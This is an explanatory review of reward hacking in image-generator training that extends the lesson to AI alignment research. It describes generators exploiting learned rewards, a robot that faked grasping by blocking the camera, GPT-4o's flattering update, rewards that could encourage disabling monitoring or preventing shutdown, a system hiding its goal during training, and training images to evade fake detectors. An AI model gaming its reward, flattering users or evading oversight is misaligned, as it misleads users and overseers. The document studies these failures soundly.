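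Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of images without a separate reward model. Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *NORMGUARD*, trace it back to the same Bradley-Terry formula. For a diffusion model, training adds noise to the preferred and the rejected image and measures the generator's squared error $e$ in removing it from each. Let $e^{0}$ be the same error before training began. The loss is then

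$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}},\qquad \Delta=(e_{\text{rejected}}-e^{0}_{\text{rejected}})-(e_{\text{preferred}}-e^{0}_{\text{preferred}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly each pair counts. The loss falls if the generator gets better at the preferred image or worse at the rejected one. It can also fall while the generator gets worse at both. If the error on the preferred image rises by 0.1 and the error on the rejected one by 0.3, $\Delta$ is 0.2 and the loss has gone down. Doing without a reward model therefore doesn't rule out a better training score with worse pictures.

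### Reward hacking in text-to-image training

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, examined reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. They trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards. HPS estimates human preference. GDino is an object detector that checks whether the image contains the objects named in the prompt. ORM is a language model fine-tuned to judge whether the image matches the prompt. The fourth reward combined HPS with GDino.

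Each generator improved mainly on the reward it was trained on and on closely related scores. Training on GDino or ORM lowered the scores for preference, visual appeal and technical quality. Training on HPS raised the scores for preference and appeal, but the pictures matched their prompts less well. Shortly after 1,200 steps, the scores collapsed. Three broader scores, including PickScore, did not rise consistently under any of the rewards.

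The pictures changed in ways that fit these numbers. HPS led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colour. GDino and ORM led to plain scenes with the requested object in the middle, which are easy for a detector to check. None of the four rewards prevented malformed objects, such as warped tennis rackets, people with extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images and compared the scores that eight existing models gave them. Each pair had one clean image and one visibly flawed image for the same prompt.

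| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy, ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 40% |

Metrics with similar accuracies in this table can fail in different ways. GDino gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, because it can still detect a racket when the frame is bent. When its scores differed, it was right 78% of the time. HPS never tied, but its choices were no better than chance. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA scored the flawed image higher more often than chance would likely explain, so training on either could make malformed objects more common.

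Training on these rewards can also help. In a separate benchmark, GPT-4o rated the pictures for realism on a scale from 0 to 1. HPS training raised the score of the one-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro from 0.36 to 0.45, but lowered that of the seven-billion-parameter version from 0.55 to 0.47. A plausible reason is that the smaller model had many faults that HPS can detect, while the larger one already lacked most of them. If so, the same reward model may become harmful as generators improve.

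### Adding more rewards

One reward often falls when another rises, so an obvious fix is to train on several at once. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, combining HPS and GDino gave steadier, more moderate gains, and the larger generator ended up slightly more realistic than before training, at 0.57. But the colours were still oversaturated and there were still malformed objects, because a sum of rewards can't penalise a fault that none of them detects.

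A weighted sum also allows one reward to pay for another. With equal weights, scores of 1.0 and 0.3 beat scores of 0.6 and 0.6. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, point to a further problem, which is that the highest reward a good picture can get varies from prompt to prompt. They blame losses of the form

$$C-\sum_k w_kR_k(x),$$

in which the same target $C$ applies to every prompt. The constant has no effect on the gradient of this loss, so it can't do the damage by itself. A more convincing way to put their point is that the loss never stops pushing. Once a picture is as good as its prompt allows, the only way left to raise the reward is to exploit an error in it.

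The method therefore gives each prompt its own targets. In one version, the generator makes many candidates for a prompt before training, and the program keeps those that no other candidate beats on all the rewards together. Training moves the other results towards the rewards of these candidates. Because the generator has already reached these rewards, using them as targets limits how far it can drift. GPT-4o also checks for early signs of reward hacking. If it finds any, the program drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier copy of the generator.

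In human evaluations, this method won nearly 80% of comparisons. But only 48% of its images improved on both of two rewards, and only 17% improved on all four, though these figures were higher than for the competing methods. Average scores can therefore rise on every reward while many individual images get worse on at least one.

Hong and colleagues instead added ArtifactReward, which penalises the unrealistic artefacts that the others had missed. They ask Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can answer questions about images, whether an image contains such artefacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Using about 200 labelled images, a program repeatedly rewrote the question until the answers better separated clean images from flawed ones. The final version includes instructions to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors,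 and to ignore deliberate artistic effects.

ArtifactReward was right on 80% of the 202 pairs, though its accuracy on new images is probably lower if any of those pairs were used to tune the question. Adding it to each of the other rewards raised realism.

| Reward | Smaller model | Smaller model with ArtifactReward | Larger model | Larger model with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
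| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| GDino | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

These large gains took very little labelled data, which shows that a known blind spot is often easy to fix. But GPT-4o gave the realism scores, and it may miss some of the same faults as Qwen2.5-VL, so a test with human raters would be more convincing. ArtifactReward still chose the flawed picture in 39 of the 202 pairs, and longer training could make such pictures more common. People also had to notice the malformed objects before they could write a question about them.

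### Limiting how far the generator moves

Engineers can limit how far training moves the generator from its starting point, rather than repair the reward. Early stopping ends training before the pictures deteriorate, but engineers need some way other than the reward to tell when that is. A KL penalty reduces the reward as the generator moves away from the original. It holds back good and bad changes alike, and engineers have to choose its strength.

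Pan and colleagues looked for the part of the change that does the damage. A flow-matching generator starts from noise $\varepsilon$ and reaches an image $x_0=\varepsilon-D$, where $D$ is the sum of all its steps. Across three training methods, including DPO, they found that optimising a reward had made the steps 5% to 15% longer. If every step is longer by a share $\delta$ but keeps its direction, the result is

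$$x_0'=\varepsilon-(1+\delta)D=(1+\delta)\,x_0-\delta\,\varepsilon.$$

Its average squared size is about $1+2\delta$ times that of $x_0$, so steps that are 10% too long add about 20%. The excess appears in the finished picture as harsh contrast, over-sharpened edges and unnatural colour. The measured brightness variance rose by 24% in one setting and 46% in another. The second increase is larger than expected from longer steps alone, so they are probably not the whole cause.

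Shortening the steps afterwards, while the generator makes a picture, did not help. The reward stayed about the same and new artefacts appeared, because the network had adapted to the longer steps. The team therefore added a penalty during training,

$$\lambda\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2-\lVert v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{\lVert v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}\right\},$$

where $v$ is the network's current prediction of the step and $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the original generator's. The penalty is zero unless the step is longer than it used to be.

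For one generator trained on PickScore, the penalty barely changed the reward (0.866 with it, 0.869 without), but GPT-4.1, acting as judge, preferred the pictures made with the penalty in 67% of comparisons and the others in 30%. Two AI judges preferred the penalised version in all seven settings tested, although no people rated the pictures. The penalty also did slightly better than stopping ordinary training earlier, at 6.16 against 6.08 on a ten-point quality scale, and it worked alongside a KL penalty. However, it addresses only one symptom, unnatural contrast, and not errors such as a hand with six fingers. Pan and colleagues don't know why the steps get longer in the first place.

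### The "AI look" and rewards for realism

Many people recognise generated pictures by a polished style known as the "AI look". *RealGen* describes it as "overly smooth skin" and "oily facial sheens", and finds it in leading generators of 2025 such as Qwen-Image and GPT-Image-1. Images from GPT-Image-1 also tended to have a warm, yellowish-green cast.

Preference votes are a likely cause, because a reward model fitted to them learns to give lower scores to pictures that look real but plain. Reward models also learn narrower biases. According to *RealGen*, HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish images and PickScore to purple ones. A voter's slight preference for warm colours in one pair out of ten does little harm, but a generator trained on that preference can apply it to every picture.

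Some developers have responded by changing whose preferences they train the model to match. The makers of FLUX.1 Krea, a 2025 version of the FLUX generator tuned for a more natural look, collected many high-quality images by hand and then used preference training. *RealGen* objects that this approach is expensive and depends on the annotators' personal preferences.

Its solution is to reward pictures for fooling programs that detect generated images. One detector, built on a vision-language model, looks for visible signs such as greasy skin and unnatural background blur. Another looks for abnormal noise and other traces that viewers may not see. A third score checks that the picture still matches the prompt. The team trained FLUX.1-dev, an open generator, on this reward and, for comparison, on two preference models. They judged the results with GPT-5 and Effort, a detector that was not part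 of the reward.

| Reward | Wins against real photographs | Realism according to GPT-5 | Judged real by Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 43.0 | 14.9 |
| PickScore | 23.0% | 45.2 | 12.8 |
| HPSv2.1 | 19.1% | 39.0 | 11.5 |
| Detectors | 43.4% | 92.8 | 31.7 |

GPT-5 picked the winners in the first column, where 50% would mean it could not tell the generated pictures from photographs. FLUX.1 Krea reached 37.6% in the same test. Training on a preference model improved the win rate somewhat, which counts against the idea that such training always makes pictures look less real. But skin still looked oily, and the pictures became more like cartoons and illustrations. FLUX.1-dev already had the look before any of this training, so votes collected afterwards can't be the only cause. Developers also select training images for their visual appeal, and classifier-free guidance exaggerates whatever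 is typical of a prompt.

The detectors worked far better than the preference models, and the improvement carried over to GPT-5 and Effort, which the generator had not trained against. But Effort's average score of 31.7 out of 100 means it still classified most of the pictures as generated. Unlike an adversarial critic, which keeps learning as the generator changes, these detectors stay fixed, so a generator trained for much longer than the roughly 230 steps used here might learn to evade them without its pictures looking any more real. Pictures that evade detectors are also a problem for anyone who relies on detectors to identify fakes.

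The full system includes a language model that rewrites the user's prompt and is trained on the same reward. It learned to add flaws and phrases such as "shot on iPhone". The win rate against photographs rose to 50.2%, while the HPSv2.1 score fell from 31.9 to 28.2. Part of the gain in realism therefore came from making a different kind of picture. This suits a user who wants a convincing snapshot, but someone who asked for a studio portrait may prefer the earlier result.

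### Rewards that use the small image

In super-resolution, scores such as MUSIQ rate the enlarged image without using the small input image, so an enlargement that turns one person into another can still score well if it is sharp. A reward model can compare the two images, as the one in *RefReward-SR* (Song, Quan and colleagues, 2026) does.

Eight recent systems enlarged photographs that had been shrunk and degraded, and annotators ranked the results four at a time. They judged whether the new detail fitted the small image and whether the objects made sense. About half of the people who applied to be annotators failed the qualifying test. After checks, 4,699 groups of four remained, or 18,796 enlargements.

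The team then trained Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, to write down the faults it finds and give a score. During training, the model scores each picture several times. If image A gets 4.0 on one attempt, its scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and image B's scores average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the estimated probability that A is better is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{4.0-3.5}{\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}}\right)=\Phi(1)=84\%,$$

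where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. The closer this probability is to the annotators' choice, the larger the model's own reward. Two pictures with nearly the same average therefore count as clearly different only if the model scores them consistently.

To train a super-resolution system by GRPO, Song and colleagues combined the new reward with two existing scores:

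$$R=\lambda_1R_{\text{Ref}}-\lambda_2\,\mathrm{LPIPS}+\lambda_3\,\mathrm{DeQA}.$$

LPIPS keeps the result close to the original photograph, and DeQA, a no-reference score, penalises blur and noise. The paper reports that the trained system's results match human preferences better and keep more of the small image's content. Training still required three scores and three weights, and DeQA did no better than chance on the 202 pairs of clean and flawed pictures.

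Using the small image rules out detail that contradicts it, but where it leaves several possibilities open, the reward model can only judge whether the result is plausible. Small areas also count for little in the final score, which averages the score for the whole picture with scores for selected parts, weighted by area. If the whole picture gets 5 and a garbled face covering 4% of it gets 1, the final score is 4.85.

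## How far the lesson carries over to other goals given to AI systems

Reward models can score much more than pictures. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, train these models on people's choices because they think many goals, like image quality, are easy to judge but hard to write down.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train software on tasks that people can recognise but may be unable to demonstrate. One was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A person watched two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. From these choices, a network learned to assign a reward to each moment of movement, using the Bradley-Terry formula, under which the clip with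 the higher total reward is more likely to be chosen. Reinforcement learning then changed the robot's behaviour to raise the reward, which produced new clips to compare.

After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again. In that time it practised for about 70 simulated hours, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also wrote a formula for the same task:

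$$r=b\,(1+0.3\,h+0.1\,v+0.05\,s).$$

Here $b$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ the robot's height, $v$ the power of its joints and $s$ its backward speed. Writing the formula took two hours, and the robot did flip. A backflip can therefore be written as a formula, but training from comparisons was quicker and, in OpenAI's opinion, produced a much more elegant result.

When the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start of training, it captured part of the goal, and the software exploited what it missed. In the video game Pong, the software sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the behaviour changes.

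Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned the method into a research programme. They assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. The Fréchet distance is one of their examples of a badly chosen objective. They call it a poor proxy that gives degenerate results when optimised directly.

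Leike and colleagues also argue that a correct reward function must exist, because if any acceptable behaviour is possible, some reward function makes it optimal. As with the universal critic for images, this proves that a suitable score exists without showing how to calculate it. They do not promise that their programme will succeed.

### The inference, premise by premise

The argument from images to other goals needs general versions of the claims about images, and one further claim that connects the two.

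1. For many goals, people can tell good results from bad ones more reliably than they can write a rule for them.
2. Training a system towards such a goal requires a score that a computer can calculate.
3. Any such score will disagree with people's judgement about some possible results.
4. Strong optimisation finds those results.
5. Goals such as giving good advice or planning safely are at least as hard to score as the quality of a picture.

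If all five hold, a system trained hard on a score will do worse by people's standards than the score suggests.

The argument does not apply to goals that a program can check with a rule, such as winning a game of Go. Lambert's lecture on training language models, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, gives the examples of solving a maths problem correctly and following an instruction to answer in lower case. The difficulty with images is no reason to think that training on such goals must go wrong, as long as the rule covers everything the user wants.

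Where no rule exists, people's preferences may not fit on a single scale either. Under a classic theorem of economics, anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions acts as if maximising one number. Lambert points out that the preferences used to train language models break nearly all of these conditions. They drift over time, depend on how a question is worded and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Image ratings have the same problems, yet raters agreed well once researchers had told them which question to answer. Such agreement may be harder to reach for a request such as "give me good advice", where people disagree about what the question should be.

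Training an AI system to imitate good examples avoids the need for a score, as it did for image generators, but only where there are enough of them.

### When a stand-in reward can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a stand-in for the true reward. They consider an agent that repeatedly observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, with a finite number of states and actions. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value under a reward function $R$ is

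$$J_R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

Suppose someone wants a robot to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a plan with a higher reward never leaves fewer rooms clean than a plan with a lower one. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, so the reward is hackable.

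Their main theorem says that if the available policies include an open set, any two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable on those policies are equivalent. A set is open if, for each policy in it, it also contains every policy with slightly different probabilities. A reward is non-trivial if it doesn't give every policy the same value, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order. The set of all policies, including those that choose at random, contains an open set. The shorter version in the paper's abstract, that one of the two rewards must be constant, leaves out the case where they are equivalent. The result still holds when only near-optimal policies are considered.

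The theorem holds because value is a weighted sum of the frequencies $F^{\pi}$, so each reward rises fastest in one direction. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

Even a score that ranks every picture correctly can be hackable. Suppose three pictures have true qualities of 0, 1 and 3, and a model scores them 0, 2 and 3, which gives a rank correlation of 1. A generator that always makes the middle picture has an average score of 2 and a true quality of 1. One that makes the worst and the best equally often averages 1.5 on both. The first generator gets the higher average score, although the second is better on average.

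This may matter little, since in the same example the generator with the highest possible score makes the best picture every time. The definition counts any reversal, however small, and includes cases where the stand-in merely undervalues something good. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it clearly too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They also prove that for a finite set of policies there is always a non-trivial stand-in that is unhackable without being equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this result, excluding the case where the policies' frequencies all lie on one line.

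That paper also examines a source of error that doesn't arise with pictures. An agent that plans ahead needs a model of how the world will respond. If the model is wrong, the agent can prefer the worse of two plans even when its reward is correct, and limiting the agent to a finite set of policies doesn't always prevent this.

### How much optimisation a reward model can take

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't predict how much quality a system will lose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the loss for language models that answer written instructions. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human raters. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the large one, then optimised answers for a smaller model's score and checked how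 the large model rated them.

The large model's ratings first rose and then fell. One way to optimise is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original language model, the true quality followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the initial gain, and $\beta$ sets the damage. Quality peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The table uses the illustrative values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$.

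| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

With these values, choosing from too many answers does little harm at any number that is practical to generate. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model, although it also has to move further to do the same harm. Its results fitted $d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$. Larger reward models and more data both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

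Random errors in a score would not by themselves make quality fall as the score is optimised. If the score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average has a true quality that is, on average, 1 point above average. Optimisation then improves quality by half as much as it raises the score, so further optimisation still helps. If quality falls, the errors must be worse among the answers that optimisation reaches, as with the faint stripes that raised MUSIQ's scores for enlarged photographs.

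*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, although another simple curve fit about as well. The study treated GPT-4's preferences as the true quality.

More data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with a judge of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. With $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the divergence, the achievable gain grew roughly as

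$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}.$$

Doubling the gain that the data can support would require raising $M$ to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. The proof assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about another. Neural networks can generalise between answers, but the curve still fitted them closely. The result also gives developers a practical rule that the distance a system is allowed to move from its starting point should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

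All these experiments used a model in place of people, so they measure how a small network diverges from a larger one. They are good evidence for the rise and fall, but the numbers may be different with human judges.

### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

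OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. Developers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The standard tests looked good, and the users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and the company released the update because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

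The testers noticed something the metrics didn't show, which fits the argument from images. But the users' votes were human judgements too, and a person can enjoy a reply that encourages a bad decision. A thumbs-up doesn't record what happens afterwards.

Later ChatGPT models developed a harmless habit that was easier to see, using more and more metaphors about goblins and gremlins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces this habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to favour answers that mentioned the creatures. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and the habit also spread to replies without that personality.

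### What is different about images

A viewer can take in a whole picture in a second or two, but the effects of a business plan may take years to appear, and a large program can contain a fault that no tester triggers. Hidden effects caused trouble even in early experiments with human feedback, where a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera and only seemed to be holding it. OpenAI solved this by adding thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth. Super-resolution has a similar problem, because a viewer who sees a sharp 8 on a number plate can't tell that the original was a 3.

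Leike and colleagues propose using AI assistants to help people judge results. For example, one assistant might search a program for security faults while another tests it. Developers would train each assistant with its own reward model, on a task that people can judge more easily. Asking for explanations can also help, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to write, while a yes-or-no answer is about as hard to check as to produce. Whether this help is good enough depends on the assistants, because the reward will not account for faults they miss.

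Unlike an image, an agent can also interfere with how it is judged. Leike and colleagues write that a badly chosen reward could encourage behaviours such as disabling a monitoring system or preventing a shutdown.

Most errors in pictures do little harm. If a system fails badly once in a million outputs, an image service that makes ten million pictures a day will produce ten bad ones that users delete, while a system that approves as many prescriptions will make ten dangerous mistakes. Developers can therefore improve an image system by releasing it and seeing what goes wrong, which is much harder to justify for prescriptions.

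Images are the easier case in these respects, so the failure of image scores under optimisation is a bad sign for harder goals. But images may be harder than text in one respect, because an optimiser can change a million pixels by amounts that nobody sees, while every changed word in a text is visible.

Success with images is weaker evidence about goals that lack good examples to imitate. Developers had hundreds of millions of perfectly realistic photographs, so a system could achieve photorealism without doing better than its examples. People have also written plenty of good answers to ordinary questions, and language models learn from those before any training with rewards. But nobody has examples of sound plans that are beyond human ability, and Leike and colleagues note that copying people does not usually lead to performance far above theirs.

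### A pessimistic and an optimistic reading

On the pessimistic reading, image quality should have been an easy goal to specify. People see the whole result and agree fairly well about it, and researchers have worked on the problem for decades. Yet engineers who trained systems on measures that matched human ratings still got dots, stripes and oily skin. If image quality is this hard to capture in a formula, good advice and safe planning probably will be too. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude from their theorem that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". They recommend using these rewards only to train a system under controlled conditions, and testing the result before anyone relies on it.

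That recommendation is sensible, but the theorem alone doesn't justify so strong a conclusion, because it covers trivial reversals as well as disastrous ones. The image experiments are also more encouraging, since training on some learned scores improved pictures. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that, with some care, developers have usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

The optimistic reading rests on the fact that image generators became photorealistic through data and feedback, without a formula for realism. Grace argues that what matters is how close a learned goal comes to the intended one. She reasons that some difference between the two must be tolerable, since people's values also differ, and that more data should reduce it. If a system learned her values as well as generators have learned faces, she thinks it might carry them out better than she does. She allows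 for one serious exception, a system that acquires a different goal and hides it during training, because that goal could be arbitrarily far from the intended one.

A common reply is that a face generator draws typical faces, whereas a planner searches for the plan with the highest score. Image models do much worse at that kind of search, and their most probable pictures are blurred or cartoon-like. This reply is strong for systems that search hard for a maximum. But Grace doubts that most useful systems will work that way, since customers have reason to avoid a product that pursues its goal by unexpected means, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules.

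Current chatbots fall between these two descriptions. OpenAI trains its models first on good answers written by people or by other models, and then with reinforcement learning on several rewards. The first step resembles the training that made image generators photorealistic, and the second resembles the training that gave some of them oversaturated colours. The optimistic reading is therefore more convincing for systems that stay close to good human examples and that people keep checking than for systems that must go far beyond those examples to raise a score.
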